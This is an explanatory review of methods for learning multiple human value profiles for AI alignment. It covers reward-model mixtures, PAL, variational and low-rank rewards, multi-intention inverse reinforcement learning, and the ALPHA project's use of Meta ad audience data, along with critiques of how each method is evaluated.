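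The groups in the opinion survey largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the method had no access to anyone's politics. The toxicity groups cut across every demographic category in the data and differed mainly in how readily people take offence. A few shared profiles preserved much less of the disagreement over hate speech and the moral judgements, so either those disagreements have more dimensions or the search missed the right groups.

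An encoder may also infer the wrong values, because different values can produce the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may then pick one explanation arbitrarily. If the frequent flyer marks down every answer that urges people to fly less, a profile could describe her as indifferent to the climate or as tired of being lectured. Both descriptions would predict her next few ratings equally well, even though only one is true.

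### Profiles of a topic

Dynamic Moral Profiling, a method by Russo and colleagues, assigns profiles to topics instead of people. The team took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. One dilemma involves a man who could afford to pay for his brother's graduate school but has two children. The comments contain 51,776 judgements with reasons. The team extracted 3,783 descriptions of values from these reasons and from reasons generated by language models, then condensed them to 60.

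People's ten most common values made up 35.2% of all the values they mentioned, while models' ten most common made up 81.6%. To widen the range, the team counted how often people mention each value overall, which gives a distribution G₀, and then fitted a distribution for each topic:

G_t ~ Dirichlet(α × G₀)

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of proportions. Here it keeps each topic's proportions near the overall ones unless the comments on that topic differ, and a larger α keeps them closer (the team used 10). For a dilemma with 32 human judgements, the system uses the topic's distribution to draw 32 small profiles, such as three values with weights. The model then judges the dilemma once with each profile in its prompt.

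The best approach without profiles pooled the answers of several models. The share of its answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by 22 percentage points on average. With the profiles, the difference fell to 8 points. It fell from 31 to 5 on the dilemmas that divided people most, and from 24 to 11 on 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values.

Any random variation in the prompts might make a model's answers more varied, and so closer to those of a divided crowd. Russo and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by drawing profiles in the same way from six broad moral categories, such as care and loyalty. They found no improvement, which suggests that the specific values matter. But the three values in a drawn profile may never have occurred together in one person's comment, so the method can match a crowd without describing anyone in it.

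The approach also benefits a group much more than a single reader. A hundred participants found answers that merged several profiles more pluralistic than ordinary answers, but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons.

### Hidden groups and shared prototypes

All the profiles so far use a vocabulary that somebody chose, whether census categories, Schwartz's values or ordinary English. An inferred profile has no vocabulary, because training finds whatever numbers best predict people's pairwise labels. The main methods need different things from those labels:

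| Method | Stored for each person | What the labels must include |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of reward models | Probability of belonging to each hidden group | Who gave each label, and several labels per person |
| PAL | Weights on a few shared prototypes | The same, with more labels per person for more prototypes |
| Variational preference learning | A range of likely values for a hidden vector | Who gave each label, and several labels per person |
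| Low-rank rewards | Weights on a few shared features | The same |
| Pairwise calibration | Nothing | Several people's labels for each pair, without their identities |

A mixture of reward models assumes that the population consists of K hidden groups, each with its own reward function r_k. If group k makes up a share q_k of the population, the probability of all the labels from one person is

P(her labels) = Σ_k q_k × Π_j σ(r_k(x_j) − r_k(y_j))

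where x_j is the answer she chose in comparison j, y_j is the one she rejected, and Π means multiplying over all her comparisons. Nobody knows the groups or their rewards at the start, so developers use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. Given the current rewards, it calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. It then refits each group's reward, counting every label in proportion to that likelihood, and updates the shares. Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved the impossibility result for single rewards, proposed fitting a mixture in this way as part of their remedy.

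A single label is weak evidence of which group a person belongs to. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and each of a person's choices has a probability of 0.8 under the first group's reward and 0.4 under the second's. After one label, the probability that the person belongs to the first group is 67%. After five, it is 97%, because each label doubles the odds. The developer can combine labels this way only if they have recorded which ones came from the same person.

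The developer has to choose K in advance, and a mixture has no place for a person who is half one thing and half another. PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, allows this. Chen and colleagues borrowed its central idea from the psychologist Coombs, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects it to a long tradition of such models in political science. Every answer is a point in a space, every person has an ideal point in the same space, and people prefer the answer that lies nearer to them. Slightly simplified, the formula is

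P_i(x preferred to y) = h(‖f(y) − a_i‖² − ‖f(x) − a_i‖²), with a_i = w_i1 p_1 + … + w_iK p_K

Here f places an answer in the space, taking the prompt into account, and h turns the difference in squared distance into a probability. Person i's ideal point, a_i, is a weighted average of K prototypes, p_1 to p_K, that all users share. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1.

A single dimension might run from very brief (0) to very detailed (10), with a prototype at each end. Someone with a weight of 0.7 on brevity and 0.3 on detail has an ideal point at 3. She prefers an answer at 2 to one at 7, because their squared distances from her ideal point are 1 and 16. To add a new user, the developer keeps the space and the prototypes fixed and estimates only that user's weights. A user who hasn't supplied any labels yet gets the average weights.

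PAL worked very well when Chen and colleagues created the disagreement themselves. They added colour filters to pairs of images and invented two groups of users, each preferring a different filter. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, against 75.4% for a single reward. On real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, which is no meaningful difference.

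Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data. The company that collected the summary labels gave its annotators strict instructions and kept only those who agreed with its researchers often enough, so there was little disagreement left to learn. That is plausible, but it also means the test can't show whether PAL would find real groups if they existed. In the same team's simulations, using several prototypes made predictions worse than using one when there were too few labels per person.

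### Hidden vectors and low-rank rewards

Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, drops the prototypes as well. An encoder reads several labels from one person and returns a range of likely values for a hidden vector, z. The reward model takes z as an extra input next to the answer, so

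P(x preferred to y, given z) = σ(r(x, z) − r(y, z))

Training maximises

average log P(her labels, given z) − λ × KL(q(z | her labels) ‖ N(0, I))

where q is the encoder's range of likely values and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve in every dimension. The KL term, weighted by λ, pulls each person's range towards that bell curve unless her labels give a good reason to move away. This stops the encoder from reading too much into a handful of choices. The width of the range also shows how uncertain the system still is about someone, and Poddar and colleagues used it to pick the most informative questions to ask next. On two language tasks with conflicting users, they report results 10–25% better than existing methods.

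The reward model can also learn to ignore the user vector z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in a harder dataset with two or four types of user, where the vectors of all the types ended up in one cluster. The system then behaves like a single averaged reward model, although it was designed not to. This happens because people's labels are noisy and the text of the two answers is often enough for a decent prediction, so training does little to make the model use the vector. On a simple dataset about pets, the method kept users apart with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but not with an 8-billion-parameter one.

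Kim and Kim tested for the failure by reversing every choice a person made, which creates an imaginary person with the opposite preferences, and giving both sets of labels to the encoder. If the two vectors are the same, they contain no information about what the person prefers. In the runs that worked, the centre of the range changed sign, so opposite people had opposite vectors. The researchers then made this reversal a training goal, and report that it reduces the problem and improves predictions.

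Low-rank rewards, the approach of LoRe and PReF (both 2025), are simpler. The reward for person i is

r_i(x) = w_i · φ(x) = w_i1 φ_1(x) + … + w_id φ_d(x)

The function φ describes each answer with d numbers that are the same for all users, and w_i lists how much each number counts for person i. "Low-rank" refers to the table of everyone's rewards for every answer, which might have millions of entries but can be computed from d numbers per person and d per answer. Once φ is fixed, a new user's d weights can be fitted to her choices by ordinary logistic regression on the differences φ(x) − φ(y). Users don't have to belong to groups, as they do in a mixture.

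PAL is a close relative. Multiplying out its squared distance gives

−‖f(x) − a_i‖² = 2 a_i · f(x) − ‖f(x)‖² − ‖a_i‖²

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when they are compared. This leaves a low-rank reward plus a penalty, ‖f(x)‖², that is the same for everybody.

### Rewards that match the vote

Many datasets don't record who gave which label. For these, Halpern and colleagues proposed pairwise calibration, which stores no profile of any individual. It uses a small set of reward functions with weights c_1, …, c_k that add up to 1, and asks that for every pair of answers

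total weight of the rewards that score x above y ≈ share of annotators who prefer x to y

If annotators split 70/30 between x and y, a reward with a weight of 0.7 might favour x and one with a weight of 0.3 might favour y. Halpern and colleagues measure the error as the average squared difference between the share of annotators who prefer a response and the total weight of the rewards that favour it. They proved that roughly 1/ε rewards are always enough to bring this error below ε, however many annotators there are, although finding a perfect set is computationally intractable. In practice, they train one reward at a time, each on the disagreement that the previous ones haven't explained, and then readjust the weights.

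On four datasets, two to four such rewards matched the annotators' votes better than any single reward could, and the improvement levelled off at about six. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the single reward could only vote for one answer or the other. If 70% of people prefer x and the reward votes for x, its squared error is 0.09, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can predict 70% and have no error. Halpern and colleagues count only votes because the order of the scores largely determines what a tuned model writes. That is a good reason to want several rewards, but it doesn't show that an ensemble predicts people's preferences better than one well-fitted reward model.

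### Where profiles mislead

Using a group label means treating everyone who shares it alike. If a model has learned that pensioners tend to oppose car-free streets, it will tailor its answer in the wrong direction for a pensioner who cycles and supports them, and more confidently than if it had no information about that person.

Written profiles lose information in a different way. Some of it doesn't fit into a paragraph, and some is hard to put into words, such as a feeling for when a joke goes too far. Similarly, a questionnaire can't record a priority that isn't among its 19 values.

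With inferred profiles the difficulty is knowing what they mean. Suppose a low-rank reward uses two features, warmth and detail, and someone's weights are 1 and 3. Now replace the features with "warmth plus detail" and "warmth minus detail", and her weights with 2 and −1. Every score stays the same:

2 × (warmth + detail) − 1 × (warmth − detail) = warmth + 3 × detail

Both versions fit any set of labels equally well, so training doesn't favour either. She likes warmth in the first version, but in the second she has a negative weight on a feature that increases with warmth, and a developer who looked only at that weight might conclude that she prefers cold answers. It's therefore a mistake to name the components of such a model after values and then report how much people care about each one.

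Rewards fitted to anonymous votes are harder still to interpret. Take three answers, a, b and c, and two possible populations:

| | Half of the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| **Population 1** | a, b, c | c, b, a |
| **Population 2** | b, c, a | a, c, b |

Every comparison splits 50/50 in both populations, but b is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. Pairwise votes can't distinguish the two populations, so an ensemble that matches the votes perfectly may contain viewpoints that no annotator holds. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any ensemble that fits the votes, without claiming to have recovered the real groups.

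How much this matters depends on the use. An assistant guessing whether a user wants a long or short answer only needs good predictions. A developer who says that a model represents religious conservatives, or that a city has three camps on car-free streets, is making a claim about people, and accurate predictions aren't enough to support it.

### How to check a profile

The most common check is whether a profile predicts answers that were not used to make it. Chen and colleagues usefully separate new questions for people already in the data from questions for new people, because a method can do well on the first by fitting each user closely and still fail on the second. Sorensen and colleagues also test new people, but always on questions from the same dataset. A profile such as "tolerates swearing" can pass this test on toxicity ratings and be no use for travel advice. A profile meant to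 describe values, which by definition apply across situations, should also predict answers about a different subject.

A developer can also test stability by splitting each person's labels into two random halves, fitting the method to each half, and checking whether people who share a hidden group in one fit still share one in the other. With two groups of equal size, chance alone would give agreement on half of all pairs of people. The check works even when the components can't be interpreted, because it only compares which people are grouped together. For written profiles, a developer can have the encoder describe the same person twice from different ratings and compare the descriptions. Sorensen and colleagues leave the effect of the choice and number of ratings to future work. Their five random splits show that the average quality of the predictions is stable, but they don't show that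 any one person's profile is stable.

Kim and Kim's reversal test would also work for most of these methods. Reversing all of someone's ratings should produce a very different written profile, and if it doesn't, the profile describes people in general.

Another check, and the one researchers have used least, is to ask people whether their own profile is right. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked people which values they saw in an answer, Russo and colleagues asked whether an answer was useful and pluralistic, and Sorensen and colleagues list how well represented people feel as a question for future study. Asking "is this you?" wouldn't be enough, since people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. A better test would show someone her own profile next to a stranger's and ask which is hers, where guessing would be right half the time. If the profile is an inferred vector, she couldn't interpret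 it, so she would have to judge the answers it produces instead.

A person can also test a readable profile of her values by editing it. If her edits improve the predictions, the encoder's profile was inaccurate. If they make the predictions worse, it's less clear which version is right, since she may have described the values she would like to act on instead of the ones that explain her ratings.

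## How profiles can be inferred from actions

Economists were inferring people's preferences from their purchases long before language models existed. If a shopper picks an eco-friendly washing powder over an ordinary one at the same price, she has revealed a preference for the eco-friendly one. Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumption on this idea, called revealed preference, in a 1948 paper. It requires only a record of what the shopper bought and what else she could have bought, so nobody has to ask about her motives.

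A week later, she buys the ordinary powder at the same prices. Under a strict reading of the theory, this contradicts her earlier purchase. Real purchase records contain many such contradictions, so AI researchers use models that allow for inconsistent choices.

### A formula for imperfect choice

Written out in full, the choice model from the background section is

P(a | s, values) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′))

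Here s is the situation, including the available options, and the sum runs over all of them. As before, U is how much the person values an option and β is how reliably she picks what she values. Suppose three products are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her:

| β | Picks the best | Picks the middle one | Picks the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

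With only two options, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward r equal to β × U, so a pairwise label is an action by someone choosing between two pieces of text. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) apply the same idea to many kinds of behaviour. They interpret comparisons, task demonstrations, and even pushing a robot away or turning it off as choices people make, often implicitly, according to a reward.

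To use a new kind of action this way, a developer has to decide what options the person had and what each would have led to. This is easy for a label, because both answers are on the screen. It is harder when someone switches off a robot vacuum cleaner, because the alternative might have been to let it finish or to send it to another room, and the action means something different in each case.

The formula also has a well-known flaw, which is that it keeps the odds between any two products fixed when another is added. Suppose a shopper picks the green powder 30% of the time, and the shop adds a second green powder that differs only in the colour of its box. The formula now predicts that she will pick a green powder 46% of the time (6 in 13), but she would probably split her 30% between the two boxes. A developer who trusted the formula would then conclude that people care less about the environment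 in shops that stock two green powders.

### Sorting people by what they do

Suppose the shoppers belong to two hidden groups. Group A makes up 30% of them and picks the green powder 80% of the time. Group B makes up the other 70% and picks it 30% of the time. If a new shopper picks green twice, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she belongs to group A:

0.3 × 0.8² / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.192 / 0.255 = 75%

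Each green choice multiplies the odds of group A by about 2.7 (0.8/0.3), and each ordinary choice multiplies them by about 0.29 (0.2/0.7). After eight green choices in ten, the probability of group A is 99%.

This calculation treats every purchase as a new decision. If someone chose the green powder once and has rebought it nine times out of habit, the formula counts ten pieces of evidence and gives a 99.99% probability that she belongs to group A. If she made only one decision, the probability should be 53%.

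In practice, nobody tells the developer the 80%, the 30% or the sizes of the groups. Developers can estimate them with expectation-maximisation, just as they fit a mixture of reward models to labels, except that the choice model now gives the probability of each action. (ALPHA does not use this procedure.) One round with three shoppers, using the figures above as the starting guess, looks like this:

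| Shopper | Green choices out of 10 | Probability of group A |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 99% |
| Ben | 6 | 51% |
| Carla | 3 | 0.1% |

The method then re-estimates each group, counting every purchase in proportion to these probabilities. Group A's rate of green choices becomes

(0.99 × 8 + 0.51 × 6 + 0.001 × 3) / (10 × (0.99 + 0.51 + 0.001)) = 73%

and group B's becomes 40%, with each group making up about half of the shoppers. If β is 1, group A now values the green powder 1.0 more than the ordinary one, and group B values it 0.4 less. The next round starts from these numbers, and the process continues until they stop changing. Where it ends can depend on the starting guess, so researchers usually try several.

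### From single choices to sequences

Many actions only make sense as part of a sequence. A driver who moves into the left lane may want to be there, or may want to overtake and come back. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour, deals with this by letting the value of an action include its consequences:

value of an action = reward now + γ × expected value of what follows

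where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The choice model then gives the probability of each step, and multiplying the steps gives the probability of a whole path.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, combined this with hidden groups. They described each situation by a few known features, such as whether a square on a map contains a puddle, and looked for the feature weights that made the observed paths most probable. They fixed β at 0.5 instead of estimating it.

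One illustration uses a single path across a five-by-five grid. The path is as short as possible and misses the puddles. The inference is that the walker dislikes puddles, because that makes this path more probable than if she had picked one of the many shortest paths at random. This is plausible, but it is based on one walk, and the method always favours explanations that treat a coincidence as deliberate.

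To test the grouping, the team simulated 12 paths on a similar grid, five by a walker who avoided puddles and seven by one who ignored them. They allowed five groups, and the method produced two distinct ways of walking and three copies. It also divided ambiguous paths between groups. After one round, for example, it gave one of the second walker's paths a 30% probability of belonging to the first.

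They also used real human actions, although the motives were pretended. One person drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway in four styles, including a safe driver, a "student" who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, and a "demolition" driver who hit every car. The method then had to learn how to drive on behalf of a new driver, whose example drive was in the student style. It did better when it grouped the earlier driving by style than when it pooled all of it as if it came from one person, or when it learned from the new drive alone. This is direct evidence against pooling, but the styles were very different from each other, and the comparison tested only one of them.

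When a new driver's group is uncertain, the method maximises an average of the groups' rewards, weighted by the probability that the driver belongs to each group. For the shopper with two green purchases, the weights would be 75% for group A's reward and 25% for group B's. These weights depend on her own behaviour and change as she makes more purchases.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues group paths rather than people, and point out that the same driver may want to get to the shop safely one day and rush to a meeting the next. A hidden group found this way can therefore be a set of similar errands rather than people with shared values, unless the developer links each person's paths and has observed that person in different circumstances.

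Later methods mostly changed how the groups form. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) lets every demonstration have its own reward and uses assumptions about how the rewards relate to share information between them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that doesn't need a fixed number of groups. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) also avoids choosing the number in advance. It first clusters paths by how similar the behaviour is, then learns a reward for each cluster. This is convenient for telling driving styles apart but risky for values, because two people who care equally about the climate will behave very differently if only one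 of them lives near a railway station.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a 2020 study that applied the alternating method to real-life records, sorting students into types by their behaviour while learning. That study described each situation with 17 discrete features, and the method cannot handle large, continuous sets of situations. Conversations with a chatbot also don't reduce to a short list of features.

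### The value systems of a society

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn profiles in terms of named values. It assumes that members of a society roughly agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. The method learns a shared score for each value, a few sets of weights, and an assignment of each person to one set. A person's overall score for an option is a weighted sum, as in a low-rank reward, but the features are named values and the weights are positive and add up to 1. To fit the model, the method adapts the alternating procedure from Chakraborty and colleagues' work on reward mixtures.

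The team tested this on 388 Swiss travellers who had each chosen between two train routes nine times. These were stated choices between described routes, not records of journeys. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains, and the researchers assumed that travellers cared about time, cost and comfort. One set of weights matched 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average, two sets matched 81.5%, and three matched 84.5%. The three groups were:

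| Main priority | Travellers | Weight on it | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | About 262 | 0.92 | Fewer business trips |
| Time | About 88 | 0.70 | 23% on business, against 9% overall |
| Cost | About 38 | 0.89 | 16% on shopping trips, against 8% overall |

The team sees the link with trip purpose as a sign that the groups are meaningful, since the method had no access to trip purpose. I agree, but the groups may not differ in their values. The same person may put time first on a business trip, when an employer pays for the ticket, and price first on a personal trip at the weekend. The cost group also had lower incomes and fewer cars than average, and someone with little money can choose the cheap train without caring less about comfort.

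The label "comfort" is also doubtful. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of comparisons where each route was better on one of these, they let the model score comfort freely. With only one group, the model put almost all the weight on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this freedom was the reason. The largest group might therefore care about comfort, or its weight on comfort might reflect choices that time and price failed to explain.

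Another result gives less support to the idea of hidden groups. The team fitted an ordinary reward model, without named values or groups, to everyone's choices at once, and it matched 96.4% of them. These figures appear to describe the same choices the team used for fitting, so the flexible model may have memorised some of them. But moving from one group to three raised the match rate by less than 4 percentage points, while dropping the named values raised it by almost 16. On this dataset, using a simple weighted sum of three values lost far more information than merging the travellers did. The team accepts that loss in exchange for weights that people can read.

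Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to sequences of actions, this time with simulated agents only. In one environment, firefighters weigh professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, a car weighs reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The agents compare pairs of action sequences, so the data are again comparisons, although they are comparisons of behaviour. The method also asks for more comparisons as it learns, about behaviour that it is considering. The results on comparisons not used for fitting were:

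| Method | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 method, with a fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| A rival that learns values but not groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| The 2026 method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method clearly outperforms its rival for the firefighters, but only slightly for the car. It found four or five groups of firefighters where the simulation had five, but only four to six groups of cars where the simulation had 14. Before the extra questions began, each simulated firefighter also judged 200 pairs for each of the two values and another 200 for overall preference, half of them for fitting, which few people would do.

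The team chose comparisons because they consider it risky to learn values from observed behaviour alone. Someone who always takes the best route never shows which of two bad routes she would prefer, so a reward learned from her behaviour may identify the best route but rank the others wrongly. This isn't inevitable. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned from a simulated agent's actions and could still rank worse routes correctly. But in one case the agent's true weights on three values were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the method estimated them as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The two sets of weights led to almost the same behaviour, even though the estimated set gives weight to a value the agent didn't care about.

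### Different values behind the same behaviour

That example still assumes that the agent acts on its values. People make mistakes, and once a method allows for them the ambiguity gets much worse. Take a shopper who picks the green powder 30% of the time. Each of these descriptions fits her record equally well:

| Value of green minus value of ordinary | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| −0.085 | Very reliably (β = 10) |
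| −8.5 | Almost at random (β = 0.1) |
| +0.85 | Tends to pick what she values less (β = −1) |
| 0 | Takes whatever is at eye level, which is green 30% of the time |

As with pairwise labels, the choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value. Here that product is about −0.85. More purchases of the same kind would make this number more precise but wouldn't separate β from the difference in value. The third description, odd as it sounds, fits someone who would like to buy green products but keeps grabbing the familiar box.

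*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem arises with any behaviour. The same actions are compatible with a perfectly rational person who wants to do what she does, one who wants to do the opposite and always fails, and one who wants nothing and follows a rule.

They argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. A full account of someone's values and weaknesses is enough to work out her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Adding one line to that description, saying that she wants whatever she does, gives a complete explanation. Useless explanations like this one are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, and the true one may well be longer.

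The choice among the four descriptions hardly matters for predicting the shopper's next purchase in the same shop, because all four give 30%. But it matters a great deal for an assistant that shops on her behalf, which would buy the ordinary powder under the first description and the green one under the third.

When groups are hidden, a difference in attention can also look like a difference in values. Suppose some people pick green 80% of the time and others 60%. Both groups may value green equally, but the first may read labels more carefully, giving it a β about 3.4 times as high. A method that assumes the same β for everyone would report two value profiles instead of one.

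### Ways to narrow it down

One reply is to make assumptions about errors. Fixing β, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did, makes it possible to calculate the difference in value between options, and assuming that β is positive rules out people who reliably choose what they like least. These assumptions are reasonable for many purchases but bad for addiction or contracts that people sign without reading, and behaviour alone can't show which case applies.

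Varied situations help more. Suppose the shopper picks the green powder 70% of the time when both cost the same, and 30% when the green one costs €1 more. If a euro matters equally to her in both cases, then

P(green) = σ(β × (v − extra cost))

where v is what the green powder is worth to her in euros. The two percentages give v = €0.50 and β = 1.7, so the price has separated her values from her reliability. It also rules out the eye-level explanation, provided the shop didn't move the boxes. However, the numbers fit equally well if every sign is reversed, which would describe someone who prefers ordinary powder, enjoys paying more and keeps choosing against her own wishes. We reject that description because we already know that people like to keep their money. There are few such certainties about religion or family life.

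Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate values and errors together. They studied three language models instead of people. The models played games in which their own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings, with equality or with the environment. The researchers fixed the total size of the weights on these outcomes, because otherwise it would be impossible to separate from β. They then modelled choices as

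P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_far(a) + ω × P_near(a)] + ε / (number of options)

P_far comes from planning to the end of the game, and P_near from looking one round ahead. The player looks only one round ahead with probability ω and chooses completely at random at rate ε. Further parameters cover β, how much the future counts, and a tendency to repeat the last action.

Each game had 500 varied scenarios that required trade-offs between different outcomes. The researchers ran 100 of them ten times to measure how much choices vary when nothing else changes. Fitting values and errors together predicted new choices better than fitting only the values and assuming near-perfect decisions. It also predicted them better than fitting only the errors and fixing the values at those the researchers had instructed a model to have. The fit from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as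 accurately as assuming that the model acted perfectly on its instructed values.

This is good evidence for modelling errors, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may not care about its partner, or it may not be planning ahead. When both explanations fit, the method tends to attribute the behaviour to values, because the team's starting assumptions favour careful planning. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't give a unique separation. Comparing the estimates with the instructed values doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Models told to care only about the environment had estimated environmental weights of 0.88 and 0.99 in two games but 0.42 in the third. Either they followed the instruction less closely in that game, or the method inferred the wrong values from their choices. Applying the method to people would be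 harder still, because they would remember the previous nine times they faced the same decision.

A developer can also ask a few direct questions. Abels and colleagues gave language models 15 established or newly designed tests of preferences, without instructing them to follow any particular values. The models' answers suggested that they gave a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, but their choices in the games implied that they gave the partner's earnings almost none. A language model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to its choices. This problem may not extend to people, whose answers to some of these tests do predict their choices when real money is at stake.

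It might be enough to ask the shopper which powder she would want if the price and the shelf made no difference. Her answer is a stated opinion, and she may exaggerate her concern for the environment because someone is asking. She has no such reason to exaggerate in the shop, but habit and haste are more likely to distort her choices there. The two sources have different errors, so a developer learns more from combining them than from watching her buy another hundred boxes.

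## ALPHA: turning advertising audiences into training data

Most experiments on learning several value profiles from behaviour have used a few hundred people, simulated agents, or one person pretending to be several drivers. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used the audiences of almost 1.5 million advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other platforms. ALPHA stands for "Action-Based Learning for Pluralistic Human Alignment", and its training data, ALPHA50M, contains over 50 million examples. Most of the team worked at the software company Adobe. *Align Via Actions*, a 2024 preprint by Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues about the same project, gives more detail on several steps.

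### What the advertising records contain

Meta's Ad Library is a public archive of advertisements. For each ad, the team collected the text, the advertiser's name, the dates, and ranges for its cost and number of impressions (times the ad was displayed on someone's screen). The record also gives the percentage of the audience in each combination of age and gender and, separately, in each state.

The team started with 1,494,781 ads aimed at the United States. Removing duplicates and incomplete records left 1,474,367 ads from 122,636 advertisers. The team treated every Facebook page as a separate advertiser, so Amazon Prime and Amazon Alexa count as two advertisers. They turned images and videos into written descriptions so that a language model could read them. One description mentions a smiling woman and a caption about investing in Black women. More than a quarter of the ads had several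 frames, and the team joined the descriptions of those frames into one text per ad.

These ads are not a representative sample of advertising. According to Meta's *Ad Library API* documentation, a search returns ads that never reached the European Union only if they concern social issues, elections or politics. Figures on spending, impressions and state-level audiences exist only for that category, according to Meta's *Archived Ad* page. Many of the companies in the preprint's examples are therefore promoting a cause. The delivery company DoorDash promises to donate meals, and Nissan offers to match gifts to national parks. But the category is loose, and the examples also include an ordinary Nissan ad with lease prices. The selection probably helps ALPHA, since the audience of a campaign against human trafficking is likely to reveal more about a group's opinions than the audience of a toothpaste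 ad. ALPHA might therefore work less well with ordinary advertising.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe their method as training on signals "such as likes, shares, and comments", but the audience figures contain none of these. Meta defines the figures as the distribution of accounts "reached by the ad" and lists no field for reactions. Meta's *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (2021) likewise describes the library's demographic information as covering "who saw the ad", so someone who scrolled past in disgust counts as much as someone who donated. In the preprint, the team wrote about which segment "viewed" an ad more than others did. The 2026 version of that sentence replaces "viewed" with "engaged with". The earlier word is accurate because the figures record exposure, which depends on the advertiser's choices and Meta's delivery system as well as on what people like.

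The team also couldn't see which audience the advertiser had asked for, so if an ad reached mostly women, they couldn't tell whether the advertiser had requested women. Meta (2021) gave approved academic researchers the targeting choices behind more than 1.65 million American political and social-issue ads, but in a dataset separate from the Ad Library records. For ads delivered in the UK and the EU, the library does show the ages, genders and locations that the advertiser selected, so a European version of ALPHA could at least compare the audience an advertiser wanted with the one the ad reached.

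### Correcting for the size of each group

California has about 12% of US residents, so it makes up a large part of almost any national ad's audience, whatever Californians care about. To correct for this, the team adjusted each group's share of the audience for its share of the population in the 2020 census. Here is the calculation for an invented ad:

| | Share of residents | Share of impressions | Ratio |
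|---|---|---|---|
| **Small state** | 1% | 2% | 2.0 |
| **Large state** | 12% | 16% | 1.3 |

The small state ranks above the large one, even though the large state had eight times as many impressions. In the team's own example, an ad for Adobe Illustrator, California had 16% of the impressions, followed by New York and Texas. After the correction, California still ranked high, but Utah and Oregon moved up. Women aged 18–24 and 25–34 had similar shares of the audience, and the correction put the younger group ahead.

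Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that this reveals which groups are "genuinely more interested". They acknowledge that advertisers' targeting also affects who sees an ad, but the correction accounts only for population size.

It doesn't fully correct for group size either, because the census counts residents instead of users of Meta's platforms. Suppose an age group makes up 10% of residents but usually accounts for 15% of impressions, because its members spend more time on Instagram. Its ratio would be 1.5 even for an ad that Meta showed to all users at random. Dividing by the group's usual share of impressions would fix this.

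The ratios are also noisy for small states. Vermont has about 0.2% of US residents, so an ad with 1,000 impressions spread evenly over the population would get about two there. If impressions are independent, Vermont would get four or more in about 14% of cases, giving it a ratio of at least 2. California would need 240 impressions instead of 120 to reach the same ratio, which practically never happens by chance. Small states will therefore often appear at the top of a small ad's ranking through chance alone. Some of the ads are small, and one of the preprint's examples cost under $100.

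### Comparing audiences with opinions

Before training any models, the team checked whether groups that see similar ads also hold similar opinions. They first measured how similar two groups' audiences are. The following invented table shows where three states rank for four ads, with 1 as the top position:

| Subject of the ad | Oregon | Washington | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean pollution | 3 | 5 | 40 |
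| Cycle lanes | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Property tax | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| School prayer | 45 | 41 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the ads in two columns:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

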